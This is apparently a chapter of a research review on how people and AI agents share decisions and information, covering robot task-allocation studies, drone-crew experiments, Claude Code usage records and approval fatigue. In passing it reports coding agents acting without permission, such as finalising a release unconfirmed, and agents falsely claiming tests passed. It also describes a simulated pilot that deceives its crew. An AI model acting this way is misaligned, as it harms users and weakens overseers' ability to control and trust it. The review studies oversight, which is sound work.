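In one experiment, a robot asked 18 people whether they preferred fetching or building. It then followed their preference, ignored it or did the opposite. Participants most wanted to work with the robot when it followed their preference, and least when it did the opposite. But they also tended to rate the team more highly when they had more to do, and the robot had accidentally given them the most work when it did the opposite of what they preferred, an average of 448 seconds compared with 373 when it followed their preference.

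The researchers therefore varied job preference and amount of work separately with another 18 people, and found that both preferred jobs and more work improved the ratings. Participants who had both believed more strongly that the team had finished as fast as possible, although all the schedules took about the same time. People may easily mistake being busy with work they enjoy for efficiency. Participants never saw their times in either experiment, but in the 2015 one the team really was faster when the robot assigned the jobs.

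### Changing the division of work along the way

Later experiments gave people some of the flexibility that Gombolay's participants had asked for. Tausch, Peifer and colleagues (2022), in *Human–robot interaction*, had 87 people make goods with a robot. Either a computer system assigned the jobs, the system assigned them but the participant could revise the result, or the participant assigned them. People preferred assigning the jobs themselves or being able to revise the system's choice. They reported more autonomy and control when they made the assignments, but also more mental effort.

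Actual workers may feel the same way. In a workplace study nominated for a 2022 award by EAPRIL, an association for practitioners' research on learning, 25 workers learned to share tasks with a robot. They liked assigning the tasks, and felt more competent and in control when they could. This partly addresses the objection that most experiments use students, although workers who enjoy making these decisions during training may tire of them after a month of shifts.

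*Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest exception to Gombolay's result. Each of 14 people worked with a robot arm to assemble two pictures from 14 flat pieces. In one round, a screen showed which piece the person and the robot should each place next. In the other, the person placed whichever pieces they liked, and the robot chose from the rest. The person could give the robot spoken instructions, such as "finish the left figure while I do the right one", and the screen showed what the robot was doing.

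Twelve of the 14 participants preferred the round in which they could choose. In that round they were also less frustrated, spent less time idle and finished sooner. The speed comparison is not entirely fair, because the assigned round always gave seven pieces each to the person and the robot, so the robot's pace determined when the team finished. When people could choose, they placed 8.7 pieces on average.

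This result may conflict with Gombolay's less than it seems. Gombolay's participants had to stop and plan on paper for about five minutes, whereas Merlo's made a decision by picking up a piece. In both experiments, most people preferred the arrangement that was also faster, so neither can show how much people value control for its own sake. Tausch and colleagues' result suggests that people do value it somewhat, since their participants preferred to have a say even though it took more effort.

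Merlo and colleagues asked participants what the robot's choices depended on, though they did not test situation awareness. Fewer than a third could say how the system had assigned the pieces, and most of the others had not understood it or had not paid attention. The only person who preferred the assigned round trusted the robot to have a good strategy without knowing what it was. So the preference for giving up control disappeared, but people who followed a machine's assignments still often knew little about the reasons for them.

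In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) observed 21 chess players who each shared a game with an AI partner and could change roles every turn. The player either named the type of piece and let the AI choose the move, or chose the move after the AI named the type of piece. Over more than 1,100 decisions, players usually kept the same role. Their moves were weaker after a switch, perhaps because changing roles disrupted their thinking or because they switched when the position was difficult.

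Many players felt that naming the piece gave them more control, although the AI then made the move. People may be willing to give up the details if they can still set the direction. But the rules forced players to give up half of every decision, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have preferred to keep or hand over all of it.

An agent can also decide when a person takes part. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a maze game in which a language model and a person each had a marker, and the team won when either marker reached the target. On every turn, the model either moved its own marker or gave the move to the person, with or without suggesting a direction. Four of the researchers played 480 games with four models. When the person's marker was closer to the target, the three models that could reliably solve mazes alone gave the person the first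 move about 80% of the time. When the person's marker was not closer, these models nearly always moved their own.

All four models suggested a direction whenever they gave the person the first move. The person could ignore the suggestion but rarely had much reason to, because the model had the whole map and the person saw only part of the maze. The three stronger models involved the person when it would save the team turns, which makes sense in a maze. But an agent that followed the same rule in the receipts case would ask the developer about customers' addresses only if asking were the quickest way to finish.

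## Team simulations of how information passes between people and agents

Even after dividing up the work, teammates have to share information as they do it. Nancy Cooke, Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese and others at Arizona State University studied this with a simulated drone whose three crew members each know something the other two need. They wanted to see what happens when one of the three is an agent. They distinguish pushing information, which means offering it before anyone asks, from pulling it, which means asking for it.

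### Photographing one target

The crew consists of a navigator, a pilot and a photographer, who communicate only by text chat. In a 40-minute mission, they try to photograph between 11 and 20 targets on the ground. The navigator plans the route and knows the speed and altitude restrictions at each point. The pilot flies the drone. The photographer adjusts the camera and has a folder of examples of good photos.

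In an illustration with invented numbers, the navigator tells the pilot which target comes next and that the drone must stay between 1,000 and 3,000 feet there. The photographer needs 2,000 feet for the camera settings, so the pilot and photographer agree on that altitude and on a speed. The photographer takes the picture, compares it with the examples and tells the other two that it is good, so the pilot can leave for the next target. The researchers call this sequence information, negotiation and feedback.

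At each step, a teammate can push information to the person who needs it, or that person can pull it by asking. If the navigator sends the restrictions while the drone is still on its way, the pilot doesn't need to ask for them. If the navigator waits for the pilot to ask, the drone may arrive at the wrong height, and the crew loses time correcting it over the target.

### Telling people that the pilot is a machine

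*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the first of the three experiments, in which 60 people formed 20 teams with no agent. Each team's pilot was a participant in another room. The researchers told the navigators and photographers in half the teams that their pilot was a computer, and told the rest that it was a person working elsewhere.

The two groups' mission scores were almost identical, at 256 and 259 out of 1,000. People who had been told they had a computer pilot liked the pilot more and reported less workload by the last mission. Their teams also made more suggestions (696 compared with 511), nearly all of them from the navigator and photographer. The researchers thought the extra suggestions showed a wish to control the machine, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

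*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019), the group's later overview of all three experiments, adds that teams told their pilot was a computer planned less and handled targets less efficiently. It concludes that this belief alone made it harder for people to anticipate their teammates' needs. The experiment is weak support for that conclusion, because 90% of the navigators and photographers in those teams said, when asked afterwards, that they had suspected a human pilot. Cooke and colleagues point out that the question itself may have prompted this answer, but it is now impossible to tell how many of them believed what they had been told.

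In both groups in this experiment, people also gave more updates on their own status as the missions went on, and they seemed to ask less about everyone else's. The researchers regard this shift from requesting information ("pulling") to volunteering it ("pushing") as a sign that a team is maturing.

### A pilot that did not anticipate

For the second experiment, the US Air Force Research Laboratory built an artificial pilot on ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought. The pilot had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. In 120 test runs with simple simulated teammates, it scored 889 out of 1,000 for its flying, well above the average for human novices, but it averaged 608 with real people.

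Technical faults explain some of the drop, because the model stopped responding to its teammates in four missions. Other evidence suggests that it was also a poor teammate when it worked. Ten teams flew with the model, ten with a novice human pilot, and ten with a trained experimenter who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right times.

| Average | Cognitive model as pilot | Novice as pilot | Trained experimenter as pilot |
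|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mission score, out of 1,000 | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score, out of 1,000 | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target, out of 1,000 | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork, 1 to 5 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates among team members | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

Teams with the model and teams with a novice did not differ reliably in their mission scores. But teams with the model were less efficient at individual targets, where a crew depends most on getting information in time. Only the teams with the experimenter improved over the five missions, and the scores of the teams with the model fell.

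The researchers also introduced unexpected obstacles, such as a new target in the middle of a mission. The odds that a team overcame an obstacle were about four times as high with the experimenter as with a novice, and about seven times as high with the experimenter as with the model.

The model could do its own job and answer questions, but it did not anticipate what its teammates would need or tell them in time. Its human teammates then seemed to communicate the same way. In teams with a novice pilot, questions about other people's status fell from 14.2 in the first mission to 7.4 in the last, as members learned to supply information unasked. In the model's teams, the number stayed between five and six, and these teams gave fewer status updates than either of the other groups. The researchers call this entrainment, meaning that one member's way of communicating changes everyone else's.

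This matters for decisions because an agent also needs information from people. Suppose the developer in the receipts case hears at lunch that the network team will open the firewall on Thursday. If the developer is used to an agent that volunteers nothing, they may not think to mention it, and the agent will keep treating the outside mail company as the quickest solution.

Teams that pushed more information also performed better and overcame more obstacles. In a 2017 analysis, Demir, McNeese and Cooke found that pulling information was less strongly related to performance. One likely reason is that people can only ask for information they know they're missing. A photographer can't ask about a new target that nobody has mentioned, and the developer has no reason to ask whether a firewall is blocking the mail service.

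The evidence for entrainment is weaker than the evidence that the model was a poor teammate. The model could not handle ambiguous messages, so the researchers gave its human teammates a template for writing to it. The template may have discouraged people from volunteering information, regardless of how the pilot behaved. The counts also cover the whole team, so the shortage of updates is probably due in part to the model sending few itself. The researchers describe these teams as pulling information more than they pushed it, but the published counts show about 15 status updates and fewer than six inquiries, so it is safer to say that they did less of both.

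The link between pushing and performance has a similar weakness, since a crew that is doing well has more time to keep everyone informed. The comparison with the trained experimenter comes closer to testing cause and effect, because the researchers decided how that pilot communicated, but the experimenter was also a better pilot than the novices. Surprisingly, the script worked largely by having the experimenter ask teammates for information when it was due, which prompted them to share it on time. A well-timed question from an agent may therefore teach people what to volunteer later.

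### When displays fail and when the agent fails

In the third experiment, a trained experimenter played an artificial pilot with a limited vocabulary. Twenty teams flew ten missions in two sessions, one or two weeks apart. From the second mission on, they faced automation failures, in which the pilot or photographer lost information from a display, and agent failures, in which the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what came next. The last mission also included a simulated cyber-attack, in which the pilot flew the drone to a site known to be dangerous while telling its teammates otherwise.

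As the missions went on, the teams performed better, pushed more information and pulled less. They overcame a growing number of the display failures but a shrinking number of the agent failures, and they did badly against the attack. A person whose display goes blank knows what is missing and can ask for it, but an agent that has misunderstood something may carry on normally, so someone else has to notice. In the attack, people could find out the truth only by comparing the pilot's messages with other information.

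One team that overcame every failure, including the attack, sent more messages during each one, and all three members took part. In a team that did poorly, the navigator sent nothing during the agent failure, and the photographer either did not realise the attack was happening or did not anticipate what the others needed. Two teams are too few to prove much, but they illustrate that people who have learned a routine for what to send, and when, also have to recognise when it no longer fits.

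Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, used the same task with 30 teams and a scripted "AI" pilot that never pushed information to anyone. Navigators pushed more information to the pilot than to the photographer, and even more once failures began, whereas strong entrainment should have led them to stop volunteering information to the pilot. The abstract says that pushing between people and the pilot decreased under failures, which does not fit these detailed results. The experiment cannot rule out entrainment because it had no comparison pilot that did push information, but it does show that when the task plainly requires it, people will keep giving information to a teammate that volunteers none.

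### Why moderately flexible teams did best

The researchers also measured the rhythm of each team's messages. They recorded whether each member had sent anything in each minute, then calculated how much of the pattern consisted of repeated sequences, from 0% for a pattern that never repeated to 100% for one that repeated perfectly. In examples from the second experiment, a team with a novice pilot scored 34%, one with the experimenter 47% and one with the model 52%. The researchers describe the three groups as unstable, moderately stable and rigid, respectively.

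Some regularity helps because people can prepare for what they expect. If the altitude always arrives a minute before the target, the photographer can have the camera ready. In an unstable team, members have to work out the exchange again at each target. A rigid team may leave out a message that an unexpected target requires, because it repeats the sequence that suits ordinary targets. Silence can also count as repetition. For several minutes late in the example mission, nobody in the model's team wrote anything, and this contributed to its high score.

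Grimm and colleagues, in *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, measured flexibility differently, by how much a team's messages, its use of the controls and the drone's movements reorganised as conditions changed. The experimenter's teams reorganised all three and adapted to the most obstacles, while the model's teams reorganised least. The study had the same design and number of teams as the second experiment and appears to analyse the same data, so it is probably not independent confirmation. Neither measure covers what the messages said. The best teams also had the most skilled pilot, so moderate flexibility could be a by-product of competence, and making an agent's timing less regular would probably achieve nothing by itself.

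A coding agent might report at the end of each step of an approved plan, so the developer knows when to expect updates, and report immediately if it finds something that changes the plan.

### Measuring a shared mental model

Teams that exchange information well might be expected to have better shared mental models of the task and of one another's roles. The drone researchers tested part of this in the first experiment. After the first and last missions, each participant rated how closely pairs of terms, such as altitude and zoom, were related. The researchers used a method called Pathfinder to turn each person's ratings into a network of linked terms. They counted the links teammates had in common, and also compared each network with a reference network, since two people can agree and both be wrong.

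The teams' mission scores rose by about half between the two sessions, but the networks became neither more similar nor more accurate, so the ratings did not capture what the teams had learned. Cooke's explanation is that a team's thinking lies mainly in how its members interact and only partly in what each of them knows. For example, everyone on a crew may know that the zoom depends on altitude, but the pilot may still send the altitude too late.

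Mental models are harder to measure when a team includes an agent. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a review, notes that one set of simulations revealed less than it might have because the researchers could not evaluate the agents' mental models. A language model could fill in the ratings, but sensible ratings would not show that it relies on the same relationships when it acts.

Other researchers measure only the human side. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) used a questionnaire in one study and, in another, looked at whether people's language described the work as the team's. Both methods can miss a disagreement that nobody has noticed. Lindley and colleagues, whose scientific team gave its agent three answers to one question, also followed seven members of a machine-learning research team. The members said they had believed they were pursuing the same objective, though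 they understood its priorities and criteria for success differently. They would presumably have reported agreement on a questionnaire.

Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring actions. In the drone experiments, they measured a team's situation awareness by whether it overcame an obstacle, which treats people and agents alike. But this measure cannot distinguish a team that noticed the obstacle and ran out of time from one that never noticed it. The results also depend on the obstacle. In the first experiment, the researchers interrupted communication between team members, and hardly anyone noticed because people expect delays in a text chat.

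### Predicting what a partner is thinking

*Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset from June 2026 that records people's thinking in much finer detail. Working in pairs by text chat, 50 people completed a map task. The guide could see a route, and the follower had to draw it on a map that showed only the landmarks. The researchers paused each session three times to ask participants what they were thinking. Afterwards, participants went through their own actions one by one and recorded what they had understood the goal to be, what they thought their partner intended and why they had acted as they did. This produced 2,987 annotated actions.

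The researchers then asked six language models to predict people's next actions and thoughts. The drone pilot lacked a similar ability, since anticipating a teammate's needs requires some idea of what they are thinking. The models predicted followers better than guides. When the guide could see the drawing, Claude 4.6 Sonnet correctly identified the follower's view of the goal 75% of the time but the guide's only 48%. All the models were worst at predicting people's reasons for their own actions.

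Even the better figures are less impressive than they look, because a program that always answered that participants were clear about what to do would often be right. In the test sessions, participants described themselves that way for about 57% of their actions on average. A small model the researchers trained on the data scored between 81% and 88% for followers' goals, which suggests such training can help, but it did no better than the other models with guides.

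A developer who assigns a task resembles the guide, because the developer knows where the work should end up but puts only some of that into words. If the result carries over to agents, the developer's intentions, which matter most, will be the hardest for them to infer, so they would do better to ask. However, no agent took part in the task, and people's later accounts of their own reasoning may be tidier than the reasoning was.

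### Common ground with a language model

Language-model agents can communicate more easily than the drone pilot could, but volunteering more information does not necessarily help. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) tested all-agent teams whose members could message one another freely. More communication did not improve results, and teams of the weakest model did worse. Most messages were status reports to a lead agent that received each worker's results anyway. Volunteering information helped the drone crews because each member lacked information the others had.

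*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tests whether a person and a language model can establish common ground, meaning knowledge that both have and both know they share. Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1 on a series of puzzles. The helper could see a target pattern of four pieces, and the worker had to find those pieces among 24 and arrange them. Half the people were helpers and half were workers, with GPT-4.1 taking the other role. In half the pairs, the helper also received pictures of the worker's progress.

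Pairs completed more puzzles correctly when the helper could see the board. When the helper could not see it, pairs used about as many words but asked for clarification and corrected each other less. Earlier research on human pairs would predict more talk in that condition, as people check and correct what they can no longer see. Accuracy did not improve from one puzzle to the next in either condition, although the same pieces reappeared.

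Some exchanges in the logs may explain this. When one person without a shared view asked whether a piece was right, the model replied that it could not see the person's progress and went on to the next instruction. In another session, a person told the model to rotate a piece and had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle. People adapted more than the model did. Some began to use the identification numbers the model had introduced for the pieces, while the model kept repeating long descriptions of pieces that both already knew.

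This resembles the drone finding in that the model rarely checked whether it had been understood, and the people working with it also checked less when they most needed to. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the experiment had no human partners for comparison and did not vary how much information the model volunteered. GPT-4.1 was also an old model by then, and Poelitz and colleagues expect other models to behave differently. The result about the shared view seems more likely to last, since it depends on what the person can see and not on how well the agent communicates. A developer who can look at the agent's current changes does not have to rely on the agent to decide what to mention. But a shared view does not always improve accuracy. In the map task, pairs of people drew the route about equally accurately whether or not the guide could see the drawing.

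### Keeping information current

The drone missions lasted 40 minutes and their goal never changed, but over several months, information a team has already shared can become misleading. Lindley and colleagues examined this problem in three case studies published in November 2026. In the machine-learning team, members' understanding diverged between fortnightly reviews, and agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

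The researchers' own team kept its goals, specifications and 186 meeting transcripts in a repository that its agents could read. The agents consulted the written goals first, but people often changed their minds in meetings without updating those goals. An agent could therefore follow a written goal and do something the team no longer wanted.

In the scientific team, much as in the drone task, information was available to anyone who asked, but nobody supplied it at the right time. The shared repository did not highlight changes, and agents did not reliably raise earlier information when it became relevant. The team had more success when its agent asked structured questions, one at a time, before starting work. Members discussed their answers and discovered where they disagreed. Like the experimenter's script in the drone task, this practice used an agent's questions to get people to share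 what they knew. The researchers did not compare teams with and without it, so it is unclear how much the questions help.

Lindley and colleagues suggest that agents prompt people to re-examine their shared understanding when an action depends on information that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. At step five of the receipts plan, the agent might have a note from March that the company allows outside mail services. Before relying on it, the agent should show the developer the note and its date, and ask whether the permission still holds and covers customers' addresses.

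## Usage records of deployed coding agents

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a few hours at most, so people had little time to form habits with an agent. Companies that sell coding agents have records of people using them for months on their own work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses such records to study how much freedom people give an agent and how that changes as they gain experience.

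### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic makes Claude Code, so its researchers could follow whole sessions there. A session consists of turns, in which the user writes a message and the agent works until it finishes or asks a question, or until the user interrupts it. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes. The researchers also sampled almost a million individual actions from Anthropic's public API, the service through which other companies run agents on its models, but they could not link those actions into sessions.

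The researchers could not read the records themselves for privacy reasons, so Claude, the model that also powers the agent, judged how complex each task was, why someone had interrupted and whether a person was involved. The researchers checked these judgements against internal data where they could, and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The approval and interruption rates are probably more reliable than Claude's judgements of why people interrupted, because a program can count settings and key presses without interpreting them.

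At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

Anthropic sees experienced users' advance approvals and interruptions as parts of the same change in oversight. Users who approve each action rarely need to interrupt because they can refuse a bad one before it starts, while users who approve everything in advance have to notice problems and stop the agent. On this reading, experienced users have moved from approving each action to actively monitoring the agent and intervening when needed.

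The pattern was similar in the API sample. A person seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, and both figures are upper limits because of Claude's errors. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical in a long task. It estimates that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible, such as e-mailing a customer. That is reassuring about the average action, but a long task can still include an irreversible one. In the receipts case, sending the first addresses to the outside mail company would be one action among perhaps hundreds.

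### When the agent pauses

Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason, and these were the most common reasons.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
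|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they wanted | 5% |

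The most common reason for pausing was to offer a choice of approaches, which is encouraging because the coding agent should do the same when it meets the firewall. But the figures don't measure whether the agent paused at the right moments. An agent that asked about the layout of the receipts but didn't mention customers' addresses would still add to the total. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may have been unnecessary, and that features such as plan mode may have affected how often the agent asked.

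Independent records show a different pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs, with data up to September 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counted. Baumann and colleagues seem to have counted only questions the agent asked through its built-in tool, which would leave out a question at the end of an ordinary reply. Anthropic's categories are broader and include waiting for test results. The users also differed. SWE-chat's users were early adopters of a new logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions came from the tool's own developers. Until someone applies one definition to both sets of records, it is unclear whether the agent or the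 user stops the work more often.

Baumann and colleagues also found that after about 46% of turns, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that it had failed. Anthropic's interruption rate leaves out these responses. The 46% figure is approximate because a language model labelled the messages, but it is roughly ten times the interruption rate. Most of the steering in these sessions took place after the agent had finished a turn, so a developer who never interrupts may still be directing the work closely.

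### Why experienced users might interrupt more

The switch to automatic approval is unlikely to explain the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose people who approve actions automatically and people who approve each one interrupt at different fixed rates, and only the share of automatic sessions changes, from 20% to 40%. For the average to rise from 5% to 9% of turns, people using automatic approval would have to interrupt about 21% of turns and everyone else about 1%. This calculation is rough because it assumes both kinds of session have the same number of turns. But a twentyfold gap seems implausible, so experienced users probably differ in other ways too.

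Users with many sessions may be different people from those with few. Anthropic's comparison covers accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in mid-February had averaged about five a day, including weekends. People who use an agent that heavily may have preferred automatic approval from the start. As the number of sessions rises, lighter users drop out of the comparison, so the average rate of automatic approval can change even if no individual's does.

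Experienced users may also take on harder work, as Anthropic concedes, and people interrupt more on complex tasks. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that 2.1% of individual users of OpenAI's Codex sent at least one request in December 2025 that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. These figures are a model's estimates and compare calendar months rather than users' levels of experience, but they show how quickly the mix of tasks can change.

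Fatigue could produce the same two trends. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving, and developers may turn the prompts off for the same reasons. A developer who turned them off because they were tired would still interrupt the agent on noticing something wrong, so their records would look the same as those of a developer who was watching closely.

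Some interruptions may also come after a mistake that an approval prompt would have caught. Stopping the agent after it has sent 40 customers' addresses to the outside company counts as one interruption, and so does stopping it before it sends any.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what developers correct. In 20,574 sessions, more than a quarter of them from an earlier release of SWE-chat, a language model identified about 16,000 episodes in which developers objected to something the agent had done. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of these and misread what the developer wanted in 27%. About 90% of the episodes only wasted effort and reduced trust. Eleven did damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those the agent had acted without permission, for example by finalising a release without confirmation. A confirmation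 prompt might well have prevented some of these, but it would have helped less with misreadings, which may become obvious only when the developer sees the result.

Anthropic's records could separate these explanations if researchers followed the same people over time.

| Explanation | What the records would show if it were right |
|---|---|
| People move from approving to monitoring | The same person, on tasks of similar difficulty, interrupts more after switching to automatic approval, usually before any harm |
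| Heavy users differ from the start | People who later reach 750 sessions already approve automatically and interrupt more in their first 50 |
| Tasks get harder | The rise disappears among tasks of equal difficulty |
| People tire of prompts | People switch to automatic approval after long runs of prompts that they approved within a second or two |
| Interruptions are late corrections | More interruptions come after the unwanted action, and people have to undo more work |

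More than one of these could be true. It would also help if Anthropic broke down the reasons for interrupting by users' experience. The extra interruptions might be corrections, which would support Anthropic's interpretation, or they might come from users growing impatient with a slow agent. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success on their hardest tasks doubled. So users don't necessarily intervene more as they gain experience if the agent is also improving.

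Outsiders could do some of this work. In Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, outside groups chose their own questions and each analysed about 250,000 conversations through the company's privacy tool. But researchers cannot tell from such records whether a person who did nothing was watching. A more direct test would be to introduce a harmful step while an agent runs without prompts and measure how often people stop it in time.

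### Approval fatigue

Anthropic has published a test of this kind for approval prompts. Its engineers had already described approval fatigue among Claude Code's users in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reported that users accepted 93% of the prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, gives a figure of 97%.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, because most commands are harmless. If 97 commands in 100 are safe, a careful developer will approve 97. A test with planted commands gives better evidence. A research company paid 1,053 people to do coding work with the agent, and replaced one prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

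The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, although people who saw the command late may have differed in other ways from those who saw it early. But about five in six people approved the command even near the beginning, so tiredness within the session can explain only a small part of the failure. They may already have been in the habit of approving commands, or may not have understood what they were reading.

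*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found signs of both problems in 290 reports of agents harming users' files. The way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave them too little information. Such prompts typically show a command but not its effect on the files, so users have little to check, as with RoboLeader's recommendations without reasons. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

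The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them careless, but knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the test to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. The low detection rate is still hard to dismiss, because the command was meant to be obvious.

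In June 2026, 62% of users had at some point either turned off all approval prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with every prompt off. These users still had authority over decisions because they could turn the prompts back on, but they had given up the chance to judge each action before the agent took it.

Asking people for approval less often might make them read each request more carefully. Gomes and McPeak say in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's users stopped reading prompts carefully after enough repetition. In a mode where an automated check handles most approvals, about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once. They give no figures on whether users judge these rarer requests better, which a designer would need to know.

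Anthropic began making its own automated check the default for most individual and team users in August 2026. New users may therefore never spend time approving every action, and researchers who repeat the February study may not find the same difference between new and experienced users.

### Who plans and who carries out the work

People pay more attention to plans than to permission requests. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of its permission requests. In SWE-chat, presenting a plan for approval made up only 0.1% of all the agents' actions, but it was the last action in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. Some of these interruptions may be plan rejections that were recorded as interruptions, but both sets of records suggest that users often object when an agent presents a plan.

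Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined more directly how users and agents divided decisions, in about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

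This division of labour looks sensible and resembles what the chess players wanted when they named the piece and left the move to the AI. But an average gives every decision the same weight, so a user could make most of the planning decisions and still miss the one with the greatest consequences. It is also debatable who made a decision when the agent suggested an approach and the user agreed.

In the receipts case, the developer examines the plan most closely before the agent has discovered the firewall. Choosing the outside company at step five is a new decision about the approach, but it comes up during execution, when the agent usually decides and users reject few requests. The agent would probably get a more careful answer by presenting the change as a revised plan than by asking permission to run a command.

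The same study offers some evidence that people can give an agent more freedom without neglecting it. Each message from an expert in the task set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Experts still got more actions per message when the researchers controlled for the type and value of the work, the user's occupation and the model. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in success that the researchers could verify, compared with 4% of novices'.

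However, the model rated expertise partly by whether users corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. A user who steered well would tend to get a higher rating, so the link between expertise and success is less surprising. Knowledge of a task also differs from experience with Claude Code, so these results cannot show why people with 750 sessions interrupt more.

### Long runs and several agents at once

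Active monitoring becomes harder when one person runs several agents. Johnston and colleagues report that in the week before June 11, 2026, about two thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at the same time. Within OpenAI, 28.6% of users ran five or more at once at some point that week. The heaviest 1% of employees had agents working for a combined total of about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock, which is more than anyone can watch as it happens. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and know the technology unusually well, so their usage does not represent the typical company today, but it may show where the typical company's heaviest users are heading.

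Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which used records from client companies, classed 83% of the longest one in a thousand Claude Code turns as having little human involvement, compared with 9% of ordinary turns. This is weaker evidence about monitoring than it seems, because the researchers defined a turn as the stretch between one human input and the next, so a long turn will almost always contain little input. A developer who read every line of output without typing would be counted as having little involvement. Some agents were also just waiting for automated tests to finish.

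Someone who does not watch an agent work has to rely on its reports, which are often wrong when something else has gone wrong. In 23% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming that a test had passed or a feature worked. Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers' objections per message fell, but a growing share of them concerned inaccurate reports. The count includes only false reports that a developer noticed and challenged.

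## Investigations of accidents and agent failures

Usage records cover thousands of sessions but reveal little about any single one. Accident investigators instead examine a few minutes that ended badly, using recordings, logs and interviews to establish what information a system held, what the people in charge heard and who made the decision.

In the five cases below, which run from a naval missile system in 1988 to language-model agents in 2026, people lost control of the outcome in three ways. Sometimes nobody gave them a fact they needed, sometimes nobody used a fact that was on the screen in front of them, and sometimes the machine acted without approval from anyone with the authority to decide. In the receipts case, the agent might never mention the firewall, mention it only in a log that the developer does not open, or explain everything and send the addresses to the outside company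 anyway. Fuller reports would supply a missing fact, but they would do little for a developer who does not read them and would not stop an agent that acts without permission.

### The Vincennes and the climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner by radar since shortly after take-off. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the system's recordings with what the crew had told Captain Rogers, who gave the order to fire.

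| | Aegis recordings | What the captain heard |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to about 12,950 feet when the ship fired | Descending rapidly |
| Identification signal | A code in the mode that civilian aircraft use | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside its assigned air corridor | Off its route and moving into an attack position |

The military code probably came from a different aircraft. An operator had selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with the Iranian military. The equipment that read identification signals did not follow the airliner automatically, so for almost 90 seconds it still covered the airfield, where military aircraft were on the ground. The operator saw the code and announced an F-14, and a colleague added that label to the ship's large screens.

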